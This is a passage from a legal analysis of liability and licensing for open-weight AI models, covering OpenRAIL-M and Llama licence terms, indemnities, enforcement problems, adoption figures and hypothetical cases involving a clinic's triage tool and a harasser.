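The rule lost support in the mid-twentieth century. In 1942 a federal appeals court in Washington held Georgetown University's hospital liable to a nurse who was hurt when a student nurse pushed a door into her. Judge Wiley Rutledge noted that no one had produced statistics showing that charities fared worse in states that held them liable. By then many hospitals were large organisations that charged fees and could buy insurance, and immunity in effect forced injured people to donate to the hospital. Most states later abolished the rule or cut it back, although some still cap damages against charities.

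The arguments for protecting open source developers closely resemble those for charitable immunity. Gomulkiewicz warns that programmers will stop contributing without their disclaimer, just as defenders of the immunity warned that donors would stop giving if charities could be sued. The idea that a downloader takes free software with all its faults is like the argument that patients who accepted charity gave up their right to sue. The argument about patients never explained why a stranger should lose that right, and some courts let strangers sue charities while the immunity was still in force.

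The comparison has a weakness, though, because charitable immunity excused hospitals that would otherwise have had to pay. The bitcoin developers won in the High Court because Falk found that they owed no duty, and her reasons didn't depend on the software being free.

American law also kept some protection for individuals after it stopped protecting institutions. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields volunteers for non-profit organisations or government bodies from claims of ordinary negligence, but the organisation itself can still be sued. The Act does not protect a programmer who posts a model on their own behalf.

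### Equal standards, or standards that follow control

Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also wants open-source generative AI to meet the same standards as proprietary systems. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, argues that the usual reasons for an exemption lack evidence, since open models have not clearly broken up the dominance of a few companies or benefited society more than closed ones. Much of the legal analysis concerns copyright, privacy and website terms, which a developer may violate while building a model. Equal treatment is easier to defend for these violations than for harm an adopter causes later.

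Atkinson would make one exception, a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria. It resembles the exemption Wu proposed for non-commercial, fully open AI. A university laboratory might qualify, but Alibaba presumably would not. However, a clinic can download the university's model as easily as Alibaba's, and a patient's injury is the same either way. The conditions would therefore need to cover what researchers do after the release as well as why they released the model.

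Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, doesn't ask for an exemption either, but argues that obligations should match what a party knows and controls, and shouldn't broadly require developers to monitor what others do with their work. The main example is a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to collect each user's age and pass an age range to applications. Apple or Microsoft could do this, but volunteers maintain some versions of the free operating system Linux, and those versions may not have central user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to a larger product.

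California's legislators revised it to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. The exclusion helps the volunteers, but it depends on the licence, whereas Slater's own principle would consider knowledge and control. A large company with millions of user accounts could apparently qualify by using such a licence.

### A developer who knows and does nothing

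Suppose a nurse emails the developer of a free medical model with clear evidence that it labels descriptions of heart attacks as routine. The developer reads the email and does nothing. Two months later a clinic downloads the model, and a patient with chest pain waits three days for a reply.

Choi and Slater would probably agree that this developer should have added a warning to the download page. Doing so takes a few minutes, so reasonable care would seem to require it, and the developer both knew about the defect and controlled the page. Neither approach would require tracking down every existing copy. Falk's remark about known defects supports the same conclusion, and the developer was not a mere bystander, because it was still offering the faulty file when the clinic downloaded it. A research safe harbour that protected a university in this situation would bring back much of what was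 wrong with charitable immunity.

They would differ more if nobody had written to the developer and the developer had never tested the model on medical messages. Under ordinary negligence law, a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have found out. A rule based strictly on actual knowledge would expose developers who ran tests to liability and excuse those who never looked, which adds to the problem Nobel and colleagues identified with publishing safety evaluations. Slater's principle is more convincing as a limit on the duty to monitor other people's use than as a complete test of liability. Courts could still expect more testing from Alibaba than from a student.

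A developer who clearly should have posted a warning might still not be liable to some patients. A clinic that downloaded the model before the nurse's email would have had little reason to look at the page again, so its patients would struggle to prove that a warning would have made a difference.

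## OpenRAIL-M: licences that forbid harmful uses

The MIT and Apache licences don't restrict what a model is used for, so someone who uses a model to torment a former colleague hasn't broken the licence. OpenRAIL-M licences are also free, but they forbid a list of uses. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, "Open" means anyone may reuse, alter and sell the material, and the M stands for model. The RAIL Initiative, a group led by academic volunteers, writes and promotes these licences. It accepts that they are not open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out restrictions on use. How European Union law classifies them is a separate question.

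### From BLOOM to Stable Diffusion

The idea of putting behavioural-use clauses in AI licences dates from 2018, but few people used them until 2022. That year BigScience, an open research collaboration, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (trained numerical values). The participants had used the Apache licence for the resources they developed along the way, but for BLOOM, BigScience (2022) wrote the *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, dated 19 May, to combine open access with responsible use. Before then, a publisher worried about misuse could do little except keep its model closed, according to an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

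People kept asking whether BLOOM was really open. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, other models released around the same time had licences that allowed only research, so the Initiative added "Open" to the name of licences that also allow commercial reuse. On 18 August 2022, BigScience (2022) published a general version, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which anyone can attach to any model.

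Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, made this type of licence common. Stability AI (2023), the company that released it with research partners, told the US House of Representatives that people used it subject to "our ethical use license". That licence, the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, differs from BigScience's general version mainly by omitting two restrictions. One required users to disclose that content was machine-generated, and the other banned impersonating people without their consent, for example with deepfakes.

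Stable Diffusion's licence dropped the deepfake ban, which was an odd choice for an image generator. An article in The Conversation even used deepfakes and non-consensual pornography as examples of what an OpenRAIL licence could forbid. Stable Diffusion's licence still banned harassment and unlawful uses, so a publisher could object to many abusive images, but a deepfake that was neither harassing nor unlawful would be harder to challenge.

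### The terms in order

Under the BigScience licence, each contributor gives the user a worldwide, royalty-free copyright licence to copy, adapt and distribute the model, along with a patent licence. The copyright licence is "irrevocable", and the only termination provision applies to people who bring patent lawsuits. A publisher therefore has no clear right to cancel the permission when someone uses the model in a forbidden way, and would have to argue that the permission never covered that use.

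Attachment A lists thirteen forbidden uses. Some involve malice, such as exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods to hurt people, or using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Others apply regardless of the user's intent, such as any use that "has the effect of discriminating" against legally protected groups. The lender described earlier could therefore have broken the licence unknowingly if its refusals fell more heavily on one such group. The list also bans medical advice, which arguably covers the clinic's triage tool. An adopter with a good reason can ask the publisher for separate permission.

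Adopters may pass on the model, or an altered version, under their own terms, but under the flow-down clause the use restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in those terms. Adopters must also require their users to comply. The RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft, the rule in licences such as the GPL that modified software must stay under the same terms.

The clause applies broadly. Letting people use the model through a website counts as distribution. A new model trained on the old one's output to behave similarly counts as a derivative, even if nobody copied the original weights. A company that fine-tunes a model into a commercial chatbot must include the restrictions in its customer agreement. Some developers have taken care to comply. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* has a section on prohibited uses to make it compatible with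 Stable Diffusion's licence, and its publisher warns that this section stops it from being a free software licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* found that such care is rare.

Under paragraph 6, the publisher claims no rights in the model's output, and the user takes responsibility for it: "You are accountable for the Output you generate and its subsequent uses." The paragraph doesn't specify to whom, but as a contract term it can only make the user accountable to the other party, the publisher.

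Paragraph 7 reserves the publisher's right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. The publisher could do this if it ran the model on its own servers, but not to a copy on someone else's computer unless it had built in some way to reach it. Having that control might also count against the publisher in court, because Birss's reasoning in the *Tulip Trading* appeal suggests that continuing control over a system can support a duty to the people who depend on it.

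The same paragraph asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigScience meant this for serious failures, where an old copy could cause harm, and it is one of the few licence terms that deal with outdated versions. Some developers objected that it could force them to pay for constant upgrades, even to a worse model. A later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, removed the term.

The disclaimers, the liability cap and the narrow indemnity owed by adopters who offer their own warranty are almost the same as Apache's. The cap therefore doesn't affect a harassment victim's claim, and a publisher that had to compensate a victim couldn't use the indemnity to recover the money from the harasser. The publisher could try to recover it as damages for breach of contract, and the licence doesn't cap what a user owes.

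### When a user harasses someone

Suppose a games studio downloads a model under the BigScience licence, fine-tunes it to write insults for fictional villains, and posts its version online. A man downloads that version, runs it on his own computer and sends a former colleague hundreds of abusive messages. Attachment A of the licence forbids this harassment, regardless of who put the insults in the training data.

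The original publisher could try suing him for breach of contract, but it would need to show that he accepted the terms. The licence defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model, but that definition does not show that he agreed to it. If the studio left out the restrictions, he may never have seen them. If he clicked to accept the studio's terms, he has a contract with the studio, and the original publisher may not be a party to it.

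A copyright claim doesn't require his agreement, but copyright may not protect model weights at all, as Chae and colleagues pointed out. If it does, the publisher still has to show, under *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, that the ban on harassment is a condition and not just a promise. The flow-down clause uses the same "provided that" wording as the licence in that case, but Attachment A begins "You agree not to use", which sounds more like a promise. BigCode, a later project that released models for writing code, dealt with this by making compliance with its list of forbidden uses an express condition of the grant.

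Even then, copyright covers copying, adapting and distributing a model, but not using it to send abuse. The publisher would have to argue that running the model copies it into the computer's memory, and that the man had no permission to copy it for this purpose. That argument is credible, but it is an indirect way to deal with harassment.

*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) describes two remedies. A court could order the user to stop using the publisher's intellectual property, or award damages. Damages would be hard to justify here, because the publisher gave the model away and had little measurable loss, and any award would go to the publisher, not the colleague. An order would stop the man from using this model, but he could immediately download an Apache-licensed one instead.

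The studio could sue him under its own terms but would face much the same difficulties. The original publisher would have a stronger case against the studio if the studio had removed the restrictions, because the omission would be visible in the studio's licence and passing on the restrictions looks like a true condition of distribution. But if the studio included the restrictions and then ignored complaints about the man, it is unclear whether it did anything wrong.

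In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licensing, asked whether a person harassed with a company's modified model could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, and whether the company had to. He concluded that he didn't know. He wrote of the flow-down clause, "This isn't an obligation to enforce. It's an obligation to make enforceable." The clause doesn't specify who can enforce the restrictions. The duty to "require" users to comply is also unclear, since it could mean warning violators, threatening them or taking them to court.

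The colleague almost certainly has no claim under the licence, which gives no rights to people whom the model harms. American courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended to benefit that person. Mitchell mentions a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio, as a buyer of its sets, for source code under the GPL. A harassment victim would have to make a similar argument with a weaker case, because the victim hasn't bought anything and the licence contains no promise to them. England's 1999 reform requires the contract to identify the outsider by name, class or description, and "others" is a very vague description.

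The colleague can still bring a claim against the man for harassment or defamation, whatever software he used. If nobody can identify him, or he has no money, the licence doesn't make anyone else liable. The colleague would then have only a negligence claim against the publisher or the studio, and the licence's ban could help either side, as the model card could in the clinic's case.

### No court cases so far

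No publisher is known to have sued a user for breaking one of these use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of court testing among the uncertainties that publishers face. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study, found the licences still untested.

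The RAIL Initiative presents court as a last resort. It advises publishers to contact the user first, in case the breach was a misunderstanding, and then to ask the hosting platform to remove the offending model. Outsiders can also report problems to the platform. Asking for removal is quick and cheap, and could work well against the studio if it had posted its version without the restrictions, but it wouldn't remove the copy on the man's computer. The Initiative's examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often platforms remove models for this reason.

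These licences are hard to enforce, in large part because breaches are hard to detect. A company that ships GPL code without the source leaves evidence in its product, which is how activists like Harald Welte could bring their cases in Germany. But abusive messages written with a model contain nothing that identifies it, and the publisher may never hear of them. Existing tools can scan code for licensed material, but McDuff and colleagues note that they are much worse at detecting how it is used.

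Enforcement also requires a publisher willing to sue, and the RAIL Initiative's guidance leaves that decision entirely to the publisher. The publisher would have to pay its own lawyers to pursue someone who may have no money, over harm to a third party. BLOOM's position is even more awkward because its licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a research collaboration that may be poorly placed to hire lawyers and run an international lawsuit.

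### How widely publishers use them

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, a preprint by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), found that 41,700 of the 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024, or 24.0%, had RAIL licences. Only Apache licences were more common. The number of RAIL-licensed models had been 209 in September 2022 and 4,035 in January 2023. Text-to-image models accounted for more RAIL licences than any other type, because so many developers built on Stable Diffusion. Some of the growth came from the flow-down clause, which required anyone who modified Stable Diffusion to keep the restrictions, whether or not they cared about them.

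Counting repositories (pages that each hold a model) also overstates how much people use RAIL-licensed models. By downloads, RAIL licences ranked fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

The 2025 study covered 1,704,180 models on the same site. RAIL licences accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. These percentages must refer to the almost 650,000 models that had a licence, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million models would be more than 650,000. On this reading, about 78,000 models had RAIL licences, nearly twice as many as in January 2024, but their share had halved. The paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true only of the number of models.

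The two years' figures are not perfectly comparable. The 2025 paper uses "RAIL" for any licence with behavioural-use clauses, including those that companies such as Meta write for their own models, whereas the 2024 count listed Meta's Llama 2 licence separately. If the 2025 figure includes the company licences, the original RAIL family's share fell even more steeply.

Some prominent publishers have also changed their licensing. Stability AI moved Stable Diffusion from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back again. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released its R1 model under the MIT licence.

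The 2025 study also looked at an online tool that lets developers assemble their own RAIL licence from ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Users created 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests. Research-only licences were the most popular type, so many people who wanted behavioural restrictions didn't also want open reuse. The most popular clauses covered deception, illegal use and malicious software. Clauses about death or bodily harm were the least popular, and the researchers thought this was because people struggle to imagine a text generator causing physical harm.

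McDuff and colleagues argue that the next step is to track whether people obey the licences. They suggest a public forum for reporting violations, like those that open-source developers already use. They also point to fingerprinting, which hides a recognisable response inside a model so that its publisher can identify copies, and to watermarking, which leaves a detectable pattern in the model's output. Standard wording and file formats would make it easier to count licences automatically.

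In the harassment case, a fingerprint could show that the studio's model came from the original publisher's, but not what anyone had done with it. A watermark might link the abusive messages to the model but not to the man, who might be able to remove it because he controls his own copy. The forum would help only if somebody recognised the model. Even with perfect tracking, the publisher would only learn of the breach and would still have to decide whether to pay for a lawsuit.

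The paper also mentions that developers may respond by training models to perform badly in forbidden areas. This would restrict use without going to court, although other developers can sometimes undo the training.

### Arguments for the licences

The best argument for OpenRAIL is that small publishers have few alternatives. A university group can't afford custom contracts, so McDuff and colleagues say that it often has to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it. A ready-made licence lets the group release the model with restrictions, which may be better for everyone than keeping it private, even if the restrictions are weak.

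RAIL Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* also says that the licences help to build social and industry norms about appropriate uses of AI. The 2025 study offers some support, since it found that licences from BigScience, Meta and Google all prohibit harassment in similar terms. However, they might have copied one another's wording without changing how anyone behaves, which the study did not measure.

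Deterrence is a stronger argument when the adopter is a company. McDuff and colleagues point out that companies have legal teams to make sure they comply with the agreements they adopt, even if nobody enforces them aggressively. The *BigScience RAIL Guide*, published by the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom, supports this. It advises model users to check that generated text is lawful, and service providers to take steps to prevent misuse by their customers. If a bank's lawyers noticed the discrimination clause, they might insist that the bank test a lending model before using it.

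They might also tell the bank to use an Apache model instead, which would remove the legal risk without helping the applicants. Mitchell accepts that a credible threat of legal action can change behaviour, but only among people who read the terms and have something to lose. The harasser probably fits neither description. Several researchers who make the deterrence argument belong to the RAIL Initiative, and none of their studies compares how people use restricted and unrestricted models.

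The remaining benefit is that a breach gives a publisher or platform a reason to act. A platform that hesitates to judge whether a model is harmful may find it easier to remove the model for breaking its parent model's licence. This is probably the licence's most useful effect when someone publicly posts a derivative without the required restrictions.

### Arguments against them

Mitchell thinks the licence does too little to make its restrictions work, though he doesn't object to restricting use. He wonders whether its drafters wanted to prevent abuse or mainly to register their concern about it. He describes a stronger licence that would clearly bind every user, make downstream developers enforce their terms, require them to report suspected violations to the original publisher, and let the people affected sue. Letting them sue would give the harassed colleague a claim, at least against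 a user who had accepted the terms. It would also expose adopters to many more potential claimants, which might persuade them to choose another model.

The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, argued in April 2026 that responsible AI licences are unethical because they limit what users can do without requiring publishers to release training data or source code, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It recommends strong copyleft licences, and giving copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce them. The foundation has a point about enforcement, since copyleft licences have been tested in court and responsible AI licences have not. But copyleft would not stop the harasser, who could use a fully free model in the same way.

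An expert whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed raised a more practical objection. Open-source software spread partly because users never have to contact its owner. Even a rule against breaking the law changes this, the expert argued, because a careful user has to go back and ask, "which law do you mean?" The BigScience licence refers only to "applicable" law, but a company operating in forty countries would still have to work out which laws apply. Vague terms tend to burden careful adopters more than careless ones, who ignore them. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where yjernite invited comments on BLOOM's terms, one researcher complained that the rule about labelling machine-written text would affect all research on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking writing.

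Another expert warned that the licences can create a "false sense of security", because developers may assume that users are obeying the restrictions when nobody is checking. This is one person's judgement, and the study has no data on whether developers who choose RAIL licences take fewer other precautions. The warning is plausible, though, especially for small groups that see the licence as their main safeguard. The RAIL Initiative also warns publishers that the restrictions might not be enough to prevent misuse. Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that the licences can express ethical commitments but need other forms of oversight as well.

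### Who answers for the licence text

The RAIL Initiative also publishes free sample licences for developers to use. It offers them on the same terms as the models they cover, providing them "as-is" with no warranties and disclaiming all liability for damage resulting from their use. It states that it is not a law firm and recommends consulting a legal expert before changing the restrictions, so that they remain valid.

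A developer who relied on the harassment clause and lost in court because of its wording would therefore have little chance of recovering the cost from the Initiative. The disclaimer is reasonable for volunteers who give away a template and can't know which country's law will apply to it. But the small publishers who most need a ready-made licence are also the least likely to pay a lawyer to check it, so a drafting mistake could end up in the licences of thousands of models before any court examines it.

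## The Llama licence and other company terms of use

Meta has its own lawyers, unlike most small publishers who copy a template from the RAIL Initiative, and it wrote its own licence for Llama, a family of language models whose weights it gives away. Like OpenRAIL, the Llama licence forbids a list of uses. It also sets commercial limits and requires adopters to cover Meta's losses when outsiders sue. The version for the newest Llama models, Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), took effect on 5 April 2025.

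### How the use policy joins the licence

People accept the Llama 4 licence by clicking "I Accept", or by using or distributing any part of the material. The licence requires them to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which is on a separate web page. The licence states that this policy is "incorporated by reference", a phrase lawyers use to give an outside document the same force as the contract's own text. In the copy of the policy held by ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4 also agrees to the policy (*Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*).

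A user who breaks the policy therefore breaks the licence. Meta may then terminate the agreement, after which the user must delete the model and stop using it. BigScience's licence makes its copyright permission irrevocable, so Meta has a much clearer right to withdraw permission than BigScience does.

Keeping the policy on a web page also lets Meta change it, whereas the list in an OpenRAIL licence is fixed. The Llama 4 licence has no clause about later changes, so an adopter who accepted it in 2025 could dispute a restriction that Meta added in 2026. Each generation of models also has its own terms. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibit using the models' output to train other AI models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". A company still running Llama 3 has to follow the older rule.

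The same page explains how some of the bans apply. An electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, even with a government certificate, because the policy bans the operation of critical infrastructure. The company could still use Llama for other work. Meta also counts inaccurate information that misleads people as disinformation, even if nobody meant to mislead them, so an adopter could break that rule through carelessness.

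Some of the terms have little to do with preventing harm. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Products that contain Llama must display "Built with Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. A German clinic can buy a triage tool that an American company built on such a model, but it has no permission to build one itself.

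### The disclaimer, the limit and the indemnity

The disclaimer closely follows Apache's, but Llama adopters also "assume any risks" of using the models and their output.

The Llama 4 licence limits liability less completely than the Apache licence does. It excludes lost profits and several kinds of damages, including indirect, consequential and punitive ones, even if the adopter sues for negligence, but it sets no maximum sum. Apache also excludes direct damages, such as the repair bill for a clinic's crashed booking system. The Llama 4 licence doesn't mention direct damages, so Meta would have to argue that the clinic had assumed that risk.

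Section 5(c) of the Llama licence requires the adopter to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against any third party's claim "arising out of or related to" the adopter's use or distribution of the models. This applies to everyone who accepts the licence, including adopters who have followed every rule in the use policy. The Apache licence requires an indemnity only from adopters who offer their own warranty or support, and OpenRAIL copied that approach.

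The indemnity also covers distribution, which could be expensive for developers who publish modified models. Suppose the games studio from the previous section had built its insult generator on Llama, and the harassed colleague sued Meta. The claim would arguably relate to the studio's distribution of the model, so Meta could ask the studio to pay even though a stranger sent the messages. Meta could also ask the harasser, who accepted the same licence by using the model, but he is less likely to have the money.

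### A patient sues the clinic and Meta

Suppose the clinic with the triage tool is in California and built the tool on Llama 4. The patient who had the heart attack sues both the clinic and Meta. He accuses the clinic of leaving the tool unsupervised, and Meta of failing to disclose test results showing that the model underrates heart symptoms. His damages come to $2 million, and Meta spends $700,000 on its defence.

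The table shows what each company finally pays, excluding the clinic's own legal costs, if each pays its own share of the damages. It follows the usual rule in the United States, under which Meta pays its own legal costs unless a contract shifts them.

| Court's finding | Under Apache 2.0 | Under the Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clinic was at fault | Clinic $2 million, Meta $700,000 | Clinic $2.7 million, Meta nothing |
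| Clinic 80% at fault, Meta 20% | Clinic $1.6 million, Meta $1.1 million | Clinic $2.7 million, Meta nothing, if the indemnity covers Meta's own fault |

A disclaimer alone would not help Meta in either case, because the patient never accepted it. The indemnity doesn't bind him either, but it lets Meta recover the cost of his lawsuit from the clinic.

Meta's claim is strongest when the court finds that only the clinic was at fault. The clause doesn't mention legal costs, but California law governs the licence. Under the state's Civil Code, an indemnity against claims includes the reasonable cost of defending them unless the contract shows otherwise. The clinic would then pay Meta's reasonable defence costs as well as its own.

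The outcome is much less certain when Meta is partly to blame. California courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's active negligence unless the contract clearly provides for it. Section 5(c) doesn't mention negligence, although Meta used the word in its limit on liability a few lines earlier. If a court refused to read the indemnity as covering Meta's negligence, Meta would bear its 20% share and probably much of its legal bill.

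The clinic might also argue that the indemnity ends with the licence, because the licence lists only the disclaimer, the limit on liability and the choice of California law and courts as surviving termination. Meta would reply that the clinic made the promise before using the model, and that the patient's claim arose from that use. Meta's reading seems better, but adding the indemnity to the list would have avoided the argument.

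The patient can still sue anyone he likes, but the indemnity could reduce what he collects. If the clinic owes him $1.6 million and Meta $1.1 million, and has only $2 million of insurance to pay them with, it cannot pay both in full. He would then be competing with Meta, a much richer company, for the clinic's money because of an agreement he never saw.

The usual defence of no-liability clauses is as weak for Meta as for Alibaba. The indemnity is easier to defend when Meta did nothing wrong, since the clinic chose to use the model and Meta earned nothing directly from it.

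### Chinese military researchers and Llama

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. According to their paper, they adapted the model to answer military questions and hoped it could help with intelligence work and operational decisions. The paper did not show whether the army had used ChatBIT.

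Meta's policy banned military uses, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in AI.

Meta could do very little about ChatBIT. It could declare the licence terminated and demand that the researchers delete the model, but it had no way to make them do so. As Meta tells developers, it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out. A California judgment would have been hard to enforce against a Chinese military institute, and Meta would have struggled to prove a financial loss. The indemnity was irrelevant because no outsider had sued. Meta probably would not have known about ChatBIT if the researchers hadn't published their work.

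Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It treated this as an exception to the policy and extended the exception to close allies, including Britain and Australia.

The two decisions are compatible, although their timing made the ban look flexible. A publisher can reasonably trust some armed forces more than others, and American agencies answer to courts and legislators who can investigate misuse. The episode is still awkward for supporters of behavioural-use clauses. American contractors had probably avoided Llama because they read the policy and had something to lose by breaking it, but the Chinese researchers used it anyway. If only careful people obey a ban, it may keep a model from the users its publisher trusts most.

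The exception also shows that the company controls such a clause. Meta wrote the military ban and could waive it without consulting anyone who might be harmed by military use.

The Llama 4 policy still bans military uses. Government agencies and their partners can email Meta about a use that the licence or policy prohibits, but Meta considers requests case by case, so an agency needs its approval before going ahead.

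### Meta tries two other licences

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running AI agents on home computers, under Apache 2.0. Meta changed licences partly to win back developers from Chinese competitors, according to *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), a summary of an Indian magazine article. It quotes Amanda Brock, chief executive of the open-source organisation OpenUK, who welcomed a licence "without any commercial restrictions". In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the new licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

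Both focused on what developers may do with the model, but the change also affects who pays when something goes wrong. Under the Apache licence, a clinic that builds on Muse Glimmer doesn't promise to cover Meta's legal costs. A military laboratory in any country can also use the model without breaching the licence.

Meta still guides users through its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, which refers developers to a separate usage policy. The card puts unlawful uses out of scope, along with any use "prohibited by the Apache 2.0 License terms", but the Apache licence doesn't prohibit any uses. The card also describes the model as unsuitable for people under 18, and makes companies that deploy it to children responsible for assessing the risks. A court might treat these statements as warnings that a reasonable adopter should have read. It would be less likely to treat them as contract terms,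 because nothing in the Apache licence refers to them.

Two months later Meta went back to a custom licence for a much larger model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a "Muse Model License" with limited commercial terms that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement describes the licence only in commercial terms, so protecting revenue is at least as likely a reason for it as safety. Meta might still be stricter with its more powerful models for safety reasons, since it rated Muse Glimmer as less capable than its leading models and unlikely to enable new threats.

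### Three ways to handle forbidden uses

Open models commonly have restrictions inside the licence, a use policy beside a permissive licence, or no restrictions. Meta has now used the first design for Llama and the second for Muse Glimmer.

In January 2026, the terms for Google's Gemma models were similar to the Llama licence. The models came with a Prohibited Use Policy, which Chae and colleagues describe in one place as a separate document and in another as part of Gemma's terms of use. Anyone who accepts the terms is bound by a policy that is part of them, but acceptance of a separate policy must be proved on its own.

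The Chinese company Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but less visibly than Meta does for its own. Most Qwen models carry the permissive Apache licence, and neither the licence nor the model cards mention the policy, which covers high-risk uses and the protection of children. As a result, researchers have classified the models differently. Chae and colleagues treat Qwen as having a use policy that conflicts with its licence, while McDuff and colleagues list it with Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as a model family without behavioural restrictions. If specialists who study licences can miss or disregard the policy, ordinary developers can reasonably argue that they never agreed to it.

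OpenAI chose a similar arrangement for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. They carry the Apache licence and a very short usage policy, whose main condition is that users obey the law. That condition conflicts much less with the licence, because users have to obey the law anyway.

DeepSeek's R1 is under the MIT licence and has no use restrictions. DeepSeek made some smaller models by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, starting from models that other companies had published. Chae and colleagues found that these distilled models are subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from. A developer who downloads one built on Llama and notices only the MIT label could therefore have obligations to Meta under the Llama licence, including the indemnity.

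If a debt collection agency uses a downloaded copy of Llama 4 to write threatening messages, it has broken its contract with Meta. Meta can then terminate the licence, and can claim the indemnity if a debtor sues Meta. If the agency uses Qwen, Alibaba would first have to show that the agency accepted the usage policy. The penalties that Chae and colleagues list for breaking that policy, such as warnings and removal, suit customers on a company's own platform but do little about a copy on someone else's computer. If the agency uses R1, it hasn't broken any promise to DeepSeek.

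The debtor has almost the same rights in all three cases. The debtor can sue the agency under debt collection law regardless of the licence terms, but would find it hard to sue the publisher. The choice of design mostly affects whether the publisher can withdraw its permission and recover its own costs.

### A study of 500 popular models

Chae and colleagues presented their study of the documents behind these designs at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

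| What the model had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| A permissive open-source licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Of the 307 permissive licences, 223 were Apache and 63 were MIT. The 106 models with a policy included 17 Gemma models, and most of the rest had custom terms like Llama's or a responsible AI licence. The count of 106 excludes Qwen models because their model cards don't mention Qwen's policy. Qwen accounted for 19.2% of the sample, so including it would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40%. The lower share better reflects what users are likely to see, while the higher share better reflects what publishers have written.

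Downloads had almost no relationship to how much a model card covered risks. The publisher mattered far more, with Meta and Google mentioning risks more often than Alibaba did.

These comparisons rely on searching the cards for particular words, some of which are poor evidence of concern about safety. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so promotional text about a model's capabilities would count. Words from that list appear in 256 cards, a figure that probably overstates how many discuss weapons. The counts of licences and policies don't have this problem.

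### Can a use policy sit beside the Apache licence?

Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache licence will often override a separate use policy. Section 2 of the licence gives everyone broad permission to use and adapt the work, without conditions about purpose. Section 4 sets out what people must do when they pass it on, such as keeping notices and marking changed files, and Chae and colleagues read this list as complete. On this reading, a publisher that adds "but not for harassment" on another web page is trying to take back part of a permission it has already given.

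They also cite section 9 of the Apache licence as showing that users don't have to accept the licence, which looks like a mistake. That section concerns warranties and support that adopters choose to offer. They seem to have in mind the rule in section 9 of version 3 of the GPL. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this point.

The conclusion is probably right for a typical download, where the user sees an Apache label and never agrees to anything else. It is too strong if people must click to accept the policy before downloading the model. Someone with permission to do something can still promise not to do it, and a court could enforce that promise as a separate contract. The publisher would have a claim for breach of contract but not for copyright infringement. It would also have to explain why it published two contradictory documents, and courts often interpret unclear standard terms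 against the company that wrote them.

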